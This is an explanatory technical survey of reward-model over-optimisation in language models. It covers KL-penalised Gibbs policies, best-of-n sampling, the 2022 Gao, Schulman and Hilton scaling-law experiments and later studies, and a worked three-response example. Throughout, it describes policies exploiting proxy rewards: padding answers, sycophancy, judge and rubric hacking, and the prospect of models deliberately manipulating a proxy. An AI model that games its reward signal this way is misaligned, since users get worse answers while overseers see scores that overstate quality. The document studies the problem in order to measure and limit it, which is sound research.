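# Reward-model over-optimisation in best-of-n and Gibbs policies: how the loss of true reward depends on temperature and KL regularisation

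## Proxy rewards, KL penalties and the policies they produce

Reward-model over-optimisation occurs when developers optimise a language model against a learned score, during training or use, beyond the point where the score keeps rising but the quality it stands for falls. The score comes from a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers rely on it because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect.

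They can use the score in two ways. They can retrain the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Or they can leave the model unchanged, draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score. The weight of the penalty and the number n determine how strongly the score is optimised. The experiments and theorems that follow address how much true quality is lost at each setting and whether that loss can be predicted.

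### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions. For a language model, the action is a whole response y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before optimisation.

To build a reward model, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one they choose. The usual statistical model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives every response a score r and sets the probability that an annotator picks y over y′ at

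σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this procedure in full. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, and a raw score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

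The true reward, r*, is the quality that developers want, and the proxy reward, r̂, is the network's output. The reward error of a response is e = r̂ − r*. Some of this error comes from the labels. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two earlier projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators may also favour longer answers, or confident ones that are wrong.

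The scoring model is another source of error. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training recovers people's preference probabilities if some set of scores could have produced them. Otherwise it returns the closest fit on the pairs in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, and the data contain equal numbers of each pair. The closest fit then gives all three the same score and predicts even odds for every pair.

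The choice of training pairs also affects what the network learns. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the network may learn about refusals and formatting but little about subtle truthfulness, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). A network can also be accurate on typical responses but wrong about the unusual, very high-scoring ones that optimisation favours. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) show formally in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a small prediction error under the reference policy does not by itself control the true reward of the optimised policy.

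### The penalised objective and its optimum

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

E_π means the average over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. A policy that always gives one response, which the reference policy produced one time in a thousand, lies log 1,000 = 6.9 nats away. (The formulas here treat one prompt at a time; experiments average over prompts.)

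The standard objective is expected reward minus λ times KL:

J(π) = E_π[r̂] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The weight λ is called the temperature. Korbak and colleagues justify the penalty by explaining that without it, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward were perfect.

One can write down the optimum exactly. Let t = 1/λ and define the Gibbs policy

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) exp(t r̂(y)) / Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(t r̂)],

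where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r̂(y) = λ log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z.

Put this into the objective. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π_t).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π_t. So the Gibbs policy is the unique optimum, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly λ times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces this result to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) states that Gibbs policies are also optimal when a KL budget replaces the penalty. At a given KL, no policy has a higher average proxy reward than the Gibbs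 policy.

Actual training only approximates this optimum. The network may be unable to represent the Gibbs policy, and training may stop before reaching it. Theorems about Gibbs policies therefore describe an idealised end point of training.

### From high temperature to low

For two responses y and y′, the Gibbs policy at temperature λ multiplies the odds of y over y′ by exp((r̂(y) − r̂(y′))/λ). A one-point lead in proxy reward therefore raises the odds by about 10% at λ = 10 and multiplies them by about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

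As λ grows, this factor tends to 1 for every pair and the Gibbs policy returns to the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) gives bounds of exp(−1/λ) and exp(1/λ) on the ratio of a response's probability under the Gibbs policy to its reference probability. As λ approaches zero, all probability goes to the responses with the highest proxy reward, shared in proportion to their reference probabilities. The KL divergence then approaches log(1/p), where p is the total reference probability of those responses. In this limit, the policy's true reward depends on whether r̂ is right about a few responses, which may be very rare under the reference policy.

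The effect of the temperature λ depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every proxy score has the same effect on the Gibbs policy as halving λ. Adding a constant to every score leaves the policy unchanged, because the constant cancels on division by Z.

Two identities used by Choi and colleagues describe how KL and true reward change between the two ends. As t increases, KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) grows at the rate t · Var_t(r̂), and the average true reward changes at the rate Cov_t(r*, r̂), where the variance and covariance are over responses from the current Gibbs policy. Over-optimisation, the regime in which more optimisation raises proxy reward and lowers true reward, therefore begins where this covariance turns negative. The same covariance may be well above zero under the reference policy, so a good correlation between the two rewards on ordinary responses does not guarantee that strong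 optimisation will raise true reward.

### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

Best-of-n requires no training. The developer draws n independent responses from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy and returns the top one.

To find how far this moves the policy, let u be the fraction of reference responses that score below a given response. If no two responses tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by n·u^(n−1), the density ratio given in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). Its KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over best-of-n responses, or log n + (n − 1) E[log u]. For the largest of n uniform draws, E[log u] = −1/n. Hence

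KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The factor n·u^(n−1) equals n·exp((n − 1) log u), so best-of-n is a Gibbs policy with tilt strength n − 1 and reward log u. It depends only on the ranking of the proxy scores, whereas an ordinary Gibbs policy also depends on their size. Best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely as under the reference policy. This limit matters for coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy gives to the responses another policy favours.

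Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound, although much of the literature had used it as an equality in all cases. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, however large n is.

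| n | Formula (nats) | True KL for two equally likely outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 |

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives conditions for equality: each response has its own score, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a finite set of possible responses cannot meet these conditions exactly, because it can produce the same response twice, which creates a tie. The discrepancy is often tiny, however. Beirami and colleagues bound it by 2n(n − 1)δ when every response has its own score and none has a reference probability above δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the bound is about 0.02 nats. Paragraph-length answers may well be this improbable, unlike answers to multiple-choice questions.

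The logarithm makes distance expensive. Once n is large, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

Soft best-of-n, which Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, introduced, changes the last step. Instead of always returning the top candidate, it picks candidate i at random with probability

exp(t r̂(y_i)) / Σ_j exp(t r̂(y_j)).

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and t. With n fixed, a very large t gives ordinary best-of-n, while t = 0 picks uniformly among the candidates, which is equivalent to drawing once from the reference policy. As n grows with t fixed, soft best-of-n converges to the Gibbs policy π_t. At any finite n, it stays closer to the reference policy than π_t does, according to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026).

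### Four quantities that go by similar names

The meaning of "overoptimization" varies between papers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) applies the term whenever the proxy has any error, even if true reward never falls. Papers also measure the loss differently, and a result about one measure may not hold for another.

Experimenters usually plot the gain in true reward over the reference policy, E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*], which rises and then falls as optimisation against the proxy increases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted it using a large "gold" reward model as the true reward, and shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero.

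The difference between a policy π's proxy and true scores, E_π[r̂] − E_π[r*], is the average reward error on the responses π produces. Gao and colleagues interpret it as a sign of how far the optimisation exploits the proxy. Comparisons do not determine the zero point of r̂, so the difference is meaningful only after the two rewards are put on the same scale with the same zero. The difference can also grow while true reward is still improving.

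A value gap is the expected true reward of a target policy minus that of the policy obtained from the proxy, with no penalty subtracted from either. The gap depends on the target policy. Aminian and colleagues mainly use the policy that maximises true reward with no penalty. Against that target, even a perfect proxy leaves a gap at any positive temperature, because the penalty keeps the policy from fully maximising true reward. Their other target is the Gibbs policy of the true reward at the same temperature. Higuchi and colleagues also use a Gibbs policy of the true reward, but its temperature may differ from the one at which they deploy the proxy. A value gap against a Gibbs policy can be negative.

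The regularised gap makes the comparison on true reward minus λ times KL, with the true-reward Gibbs policy π_t* as target. By the derivation above it equals λ KL(π ‖ π_t*), so it is never negative. It relates to the value gap against the same target by

value gap = regularised gap + λ[KL(π_t* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

Theorists like the regularised gap partly because it shrinks quickly with data. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey results in which reaching a regularised gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε samples, compared with 1/ε² for plain reward, ignoring other factors. They also warn that the two objectives differ widely under strong regularisation, so an algorithm that does very well on the regularised objective may not be optimal for plain reward.

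Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have true rewards 0 and 1, and the proxy reward is double the true reward. At λ = 1, the proxy's Gibbs policy returns the better response with probability 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the true reward's Gibbs policy.

| Quantity for the proxy's Gibbs policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Gain over the reference policy | 0.38 |
| Proxy score minus true score | 0.88 |
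| Value gap; target: always the better response | 0.12 |
| Value gap; target: true-reward Gibbs policy at λ = 1 | −0.15 |
| Regularised gap at λ = 1 | 0.07 |

This example shows no over-optimisation, since true reward rises to 1 as the temperature falls. The proxy score minus the true score also rises, from 0.5 to 1. The regularised gap is positive because the policy has moved further from the reference than is optimal for true reward with a penalty of λ = 1.

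### Notation

The most confusing symbol is β, whose meaning varies between papers. In some it is the weight of the KL penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and in others it is the inverse of that weight. Aminian and colleagues call β a temperature, but it multiplies the reward in the exponent, so it is an inverse temperature in the usual sense. Gao and colleagues use β for a coefficient in the curve they fit to their measurements.

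| Work | Symbol used there | Equivalent from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues; Beirami and colleagues; Higuchi and colleagues | β | λ |
| Verdun and colleagues | λ | λ |
| Mroueh; Aminian and colleagues | β | t |
| Wang and colleagues | λ and β | λ and t |
| Ji and colleagues | η | t |
| Choi and colleagues | t | t |
| Gao and colleagues | β | a fitted coefficient, neither λ nor t |

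From here on, λ is the temperature, which is the weight on the KL penalty, and t = 1/λ is the tilt strength. A low temperature therefore means a large t and weak regularisation. Unless we say otherwise, KL is the divergence from the optimised policy to the reference policy, in nats. We name the target of every value gap.

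## The 2022 experiments that measured the curve

Researchers had often seen true quality fall under strong optimisation, but human labels cost too much for them to measure the effect carefully. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in 2022 for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers still use their design in later experiments, and much of the theory is an attempt to explain their curves.

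### A reward model in place of people

Tracing a curve of true reward requires measurements at many levels of optimisation, and each measurement needs many human labels because the differences between neighbouring levels are small. Gao and colleagues avoided this labelling by using a "gold" reward model to define the true reward. It had 6 billion parameters and came from the project that produced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions.

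The policy generated two responses to a prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons as a test set and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. Most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy that had first learned from human demonstrations.

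For best-of-n, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" estimated the gold score at every n from a single pool of N responses per prompt. If the pool is sorted by proxy score, the response in position i from the bottom has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. The estimate for each n is the average of the gold scores weighted by these probabilities, so it uses the whole pool. The RL experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves the policy in many small updates. All but one of them set the KL penalty to zero, so a policy's distance from the reference policy depended on how long it trained.

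Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores to average zero under the reference policy and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. The all-or-nothing labels don't distinguish a narrow win from a wide one, which distorts the scale of the proxies' scores, so Gao and colleagues also multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that best matched its predicted preference probabilities to the gold model's. They made these adjustments after the experiments. Rescaling cannot affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of the scores, and they expected it to have little effect on PPO.

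The gold model is itself a learned reward model, and the experiment does not measure the gap between its scores and what people want. One of the paper's sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55. Gao and colleagues warn that errors may be correlated between reward models, in which case results from the synthetic setting might not transfer to real settings.

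### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d = √KL. This scale is convenient because the gain in true reward is at first linear in d for Gibbs policies. The identities given earlier imply that, at small tilt strength t, KL is about t² Var(r̂)/2 and the gain is about t Cov(r*, r̂), so d and the gain are both proportional to t.

For best-of-n, the gain R in gold score over the reference policy followed

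R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for RL it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, which differ between the two methods and may depend on the reward model and its training data.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For RL the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the heights of the peaks.

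| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain returns to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score. That is the distance at the peak, not the score there.)

Past the peak, the RL curve falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. At twice the peak distance, or four times the KL, the best-of-n gain has fallen to zero, while the RL gain is still 61% of its maximum. The RL peak is also harder to locate from a fit. If α/β = 3, underestimating β by 10% nearly doubles the predicted KL at the RL peak, while the same error in the best-of-n formula raises the predicted KL at its peak by 23%.

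The RL form cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new form extrapolated much worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), with γ as a third coefficient, which gives the best-of-n curve when γ = 1. The best fits had small γ and nearly reproduce the logarithmic form, because (d^γ − 1)/γ tends to log d as γ approaches zero.

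Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then collected data up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new gold scores agreed well with the extrapolated curves, which is good evidence for the form because it was fixed before the new data existed. However, the extrapolation is smaller than the 60-fold increase in n suggests, because the formula depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence, which rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. For RL, they fitted the curves to the low-KL data and compared the extrapolation with the rest, but they describe only the best-of-n test as a true advance prediction.

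The 2022 experiments yielded no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d = √KL, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly, and extrapolations to high KL were too low. Mroueh later proved that a reward can grow at most in proportion to √KL if its tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

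Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the overall pattern with public models, using a 1.4B policy, proxies of 7M to 1.3B parameters and a 7B gold model. Gold reward clearly turned down under PPO, but they had trouble finding a downturn for best-of-n within their limit of 12,500 samples until they flipped 25% of the proxy's training labels. How soon best-of-n turns down therefore depends a good deal on the quality of the proxy's data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the RL formula also fitted methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

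### Reward-model size, data and policy size

With a 1.2B-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons of training data, β fell smoothly for both best-of-n and RL as the proxy reward model grew. α also changed smoothly for best-of-n, while for RL a single α fit every size from 3M to 3B parameters. With α constant, a smaller β moves the RL peak further out and, if the peak lies beyond d = 1, makes it higher. A policy can therefore be optimised further against a larger reward model before the true reward starts to fall.

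Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar benefit for reward models that write their verdict as text. They trained policies to write stories and used a 32B model as the gold evaluator. For reward models that answered without reasoning first, quality kept improving when the reward model was larger than the 4B policy.

More training data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but α and β showed no clear trend with data size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for a single pass and 0.655 for one pass over 8,000. Larger reward models did not need much less data to beat chance clearly, although Gao and colleagues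 note that this conflicted with other internal findings and might be an artefact of their setup.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing law for the amount of data. Their argument starts from how few responses the data can tell apart. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others. Suppose a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt, and true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. On average, then, about 2pM of the compared responses are available for that prompt, and even perfect selection among them cannot gain more than

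σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

To test this, they used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B, and recorded the highest gold score for any n up to 8,192. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain for the smallest proxy was nearly linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992. The fit was about as good with Gibbs weights on the same responses instead of best-of-n. The curve is smooth through the region where the 2022 reward models were near chance.

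The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as the square root, with an R² of 0.990, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues increased the amount of data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment cannot separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

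Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and data, and found weak evidence for this. Later results count against it as a general rule. Coste and colleagues trained five 44M reward models that differed only in their random seed. The one with the highest validation loss showed no over-optimisation under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Accuracy on a fixed test set was also a poor guide to the height of the curve when Raychev and colleagues compared reward models that reason before their verdict with models that answer at once. The reasoning models were more accurate at every size, yet policies trained with the others reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

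Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy faster. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations, which would raise its initial gold score without strengthening the optimisation.

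Two sizes are limited evidence, as they acknowledge, but later work is consistent with the result. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters were trained on medical prompts against the same weak verifier, a model that checks responses against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger models gave the larger policies higher scores, but of the criteria the verifier newly gave credit for, the share that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

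*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) varied both the policy and the judge, training 0.5B and 1.5B policies on school mathematics against several judge models. How many wrong answers a judge ended up accepting depended mainly on how well it separated right from wrong answers at the start (rank correlation −0.69 over 12 pairings). The policy's size had no consistent effect. Accuracy stayed flat or dropped as the judges accepted more answers, without the usual initial rise, so the results tell us more about exploitation of the proxy than about the shape of the curve.

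### The sweep of the KL penalty

Only one of the 2022 experiments varied the penalty weight λ. In it, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy with PPO against a 1.2B reward model at several values of λ and tracked the KL, proxy score and gold score through each run.

KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps without a KL penalty, and levelled off with a large enough one. At equal KL, Gao and colleagues found that penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs but the same gold scores. Plotting gold score against KL therefore gave one curve for all penalty weights λ. The weight affected only how far along the curve a run went, so stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL would have given the same gold score.

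The higher proxy scores are expected, because the penalty steers training towards a Gibbs policy, which has the highest possible proxy reward at its KL. More surprisingly, the extra proxy reward came with no extra gold reward, so by definition all of it was reward error. Gao and colleagues used no penalty elsewhere because it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that stopping at a KL threshold is itself a form of KL regularisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL but requires more training steps. The 2022 sweep does not support this, because at equal KL a higher penalty did not improve the gold score and widened the gap between it and the proxy score.

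The sweep is limited evidence, partly because Gao and colleagues say they had seen evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure. PPO also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows the growth of KL from the reference policy. Even the runs at λ = 0 were therefore regularised to some extent, and Gao and colleagues did not know why this indirect regularisation appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Most points on the measured curves also come from policies still in training, so the sweep is an imperfect test of the theory of Gibbs policies.

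If a penalty works like early stopping, too strong a penalty should prevent the downturn by stopping the policy before it reaches the peak. The results of Coste and colleagues are consistent with this. With noisy labels and a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 removed over-optimisation but substantially lowered the gold score.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

The 2022 best-of-n runs ended at about 10 nats. RL needed far more KL to reach its peak, and far more again to show a decline. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the PPO plots run to 150 while best-of-n stops at 8.4. (Their PPO figures use half the average squared log probability ratio, which approximates KL only when the two policies are close, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.)

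Much of the difference arises because KL includes every change in the probabilities of responses, whether or not the change affects reward. Suppose a response contains 20 places where the reference policy chooses evenly between two equally good phrasings. A policy that always uses the first phrasing is 20 log 2 = 13.9 nats from the reference policy, with no change in quality. PPO can accumulate such changes as it trains, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Best-of-n always starts from the reference policy and changes probabilities only according to proxy rank, so almost none of its KL comes from irrelevant changes.

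Theory supports the view that best-of-n achieves high proxy reward for a given KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that best-of-n and the optimal policy under a KL constraint become equivalent in the limit, although the proof makes strong assumptions about how the model generates text. In numerical checks with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between the two policies stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

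Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is useful for measuring optimisation within one method but not for comparing methods. RL uses more KL than best-of-n, but that does not make it the worse method. The two look much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, where RL at first needs a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n but then reaches a higher peak.

### What noise can and cannot explain

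Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpreted their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of such failures, relying mainly on two of its categories.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. Let r̂ = r* + e, where r* and e are independent and normal under the reference policy. For jointly normal quantities, the expected value of one is a linear function of the other, with slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the second. Independence makes Cov(r*, r̂) equal to Var(r*), so

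E[r* | r̂ = c] = E[r*] + (c − E[r*] − E[e]) · Var(r*)/(Var(r*) + Var(e)).

If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true reward on average. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately when the noise is non-normal but stays within narrow bounds.

The slope in this formula is always positive. Best-of-n and Gibbs policies favour responses based only on r̂, so their gain in true reward is a fixed fraction of their gain in proxy reward. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overestimate the true reward, but under these assumptions stronger optimisation cannot lower the true reward, because it never lowers the proxy reward.

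For Gibbs policies, the noise does not have to be normal. The factor exp(t r̂) splits into exp(t r*) and exp(t e), so r* and e stay independent under the tilted policy. The covariance that determines the direction of the curve is then Var_t(r*), which cannot be negative. This holds only if E_ref[exp(t e)] is finite, which is not the case for the heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

The measured gold scores did fall, so either the errors broke these assumptions or something besides noise lowered the scores. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the proxy no longer tracks quality. In their example, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit if longer answers were always better in the training data, and the optimised policy then writes answers that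 are far too long. Coste and colleagues saw this in a policy trained against a single reward model. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, it named the right one and then repeated, in slightly different words, that it was a major hub.

Proxy scores grow roughly linearly in d. On this reading, the amount by which their slope exceeds α reflects regressional Goodhart, and the β term, which bends the curve down, reflects mostly extremal Goodhart. The fall in β with reward-model size would then mean that larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar responses.

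This reading is plausible, but the RL formula does not cleanly separate the two effects. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats multiplies d by 1.2. This only rescales α and β in the best-of-n formula, but in the RL formula it also shifts log d by a constant, which moves part of the β term into α. The RL coefficient α is the gain at d = 1, so its value depends on the unit chosen for KL.

The β term also cannot describe the limit of extreme optimisation. Both formulas fall without bound as d grows, but a real model with a limit on response length has finitely many responses, so its gold score cannot fall below that of the worst one. Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating to more capable systems. They did not think their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they expected that the fitted laws might break down for models that can.

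### Repeated rounds

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used the RL formula to estimate what this would gain. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the distances add up, and α and β never change. The total gain is then

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The extra term grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Under the interpretation above, repetition reduces the extremal loss but does not change the regressional loss.

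Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410M policy, small proxy reward models and a 7B gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank each round but persisted through the fourth, and for most variants the improvement slowed after the third. This flattening broadly matches the predicted logarithmic curve. The prediction also assumes that α and β stay constant, which is unlikely here because the reward models became more accurate as data accumulated. It further assumes that distances add across rounds, which they did not in the variant that Wolf and colleagues found most robust, because it restarted every round from the original policy.

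## A three-response example in which everything can be computed

The formulas of Gao and colleagues describe the measured curves but do not explain why true reward starts to fall where it does. For Gibbs policies, the turning point follows from two short identities. A model with three possible responses is enough to illustrate both identities and to show how differently best-of-n can behave with the same proxy.

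### Two rates of change

Let g be any bounded quantity that depends on the response, such as its true reward. Its average under the Gibbs policy with tilt strength t is

E_t[g] = E_ref[g exp(t r̂)] / Z(t), with Z(t) = E_ref[exp(t r̂)].

Differentiating either expectation with respect to t brings down a factor of r̂. The quotient rule then gives

d/dt E_t[g] = E_t[g r̂] − E_t[g] E_t[r̂] = Cov_t(g, r̂).

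Taking g to be the proxy reward gives the first identity below, and taking it to be the true reward gives the one that Choi and colleagues use:

d/dt E_t[r̂] = Var_t(r̂)

d/dt E_t[r*] = Cov_t(r*, r̂).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and apply it to sycophancy, where g measures how far a response endorses a user's false belief.

Expected proxy reward never falls as t grows, because its derivative with respect to t is a variance, which is never negative. Expected true reward peaks where the covariance between true and proxy reward changes from positive to negative.

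The covariance is easier to interpret as a sum over pairs of responses:

Cov_t(r*, r̂) = Σ_{i<j} π_t(i) π_t(j) (r*_i − r*_j)(r̂_i − r̂_j).

A pair adds to the sum if the two rewards agree on which response is better, and subtracts from it if they disagree. With only two possible responses there is one pair, and its term never changes sign, so true reward on that prompt either always rises or always falls with t. A rise followed by a fall therefore needs at least three responses.

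### The Gibbs policy on three responses

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways. A is a dull answer, B is a good one, and C is a rare bad answer that the proxy scores far too highly.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 3 | −2 |

The proxy looks excellent under the reference policy. It is exactly right on 99.9% of draws, and its correlation with true reward is 0.87. When two draws give different responses, the proxy scores the better one higher 98.9% of the time.

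The Gibbs policy gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to 0.9, 0.099 exp(t) and 0.001 exp(3t). The target for the value gap in the last column is the Gibbs policy of the true reward at the same t.

| t | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Target's true reward | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0 |
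| 0.5 | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.165 | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.277 | 0.193 | 0.230 | 0.037 |
| 1.24 | 26.7% | 3.2% | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 35.9% | 19.8% | 0.954 | −0.037 | 0.448 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 18.1% | 73.7% | 2.39 | −1.29 | 0.688 | 1.98 |

True reward doubles, peaks at t = 1.24, and falls below its starting value by t = 2. In the limit of large t, the policy always returns C and the gap is 3.

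The pairwise formula locates the peak. Multiplied by Z², the covariance is

0.0891 exp(t) − 0.0054 exp(3t) − 0.000594 exp(4t).

The first term comes from the pair A and B, on which the two rewards agree. The other two come from the pairs that include C. At t = 0 the first term is 15 times the other two combined. The other two grow much faster, however, and cancel the first at t = 1.24, when C still has a probability of only 3.2%.

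The probability of B, the good answer, is still rising at that point. By the same identity, it changes at the rate π_t(B)(1 − E_t[r̂]), so it rises until the expected proxy reward reaches 1, at t = 2.04. Between t = 1.24 and t = 2.04, the policy gives good answers more often, but its true reward falls because each C lowers it by twice as much as each B raises it. A developer who tracked only the frequency of good answers would miss this decline.

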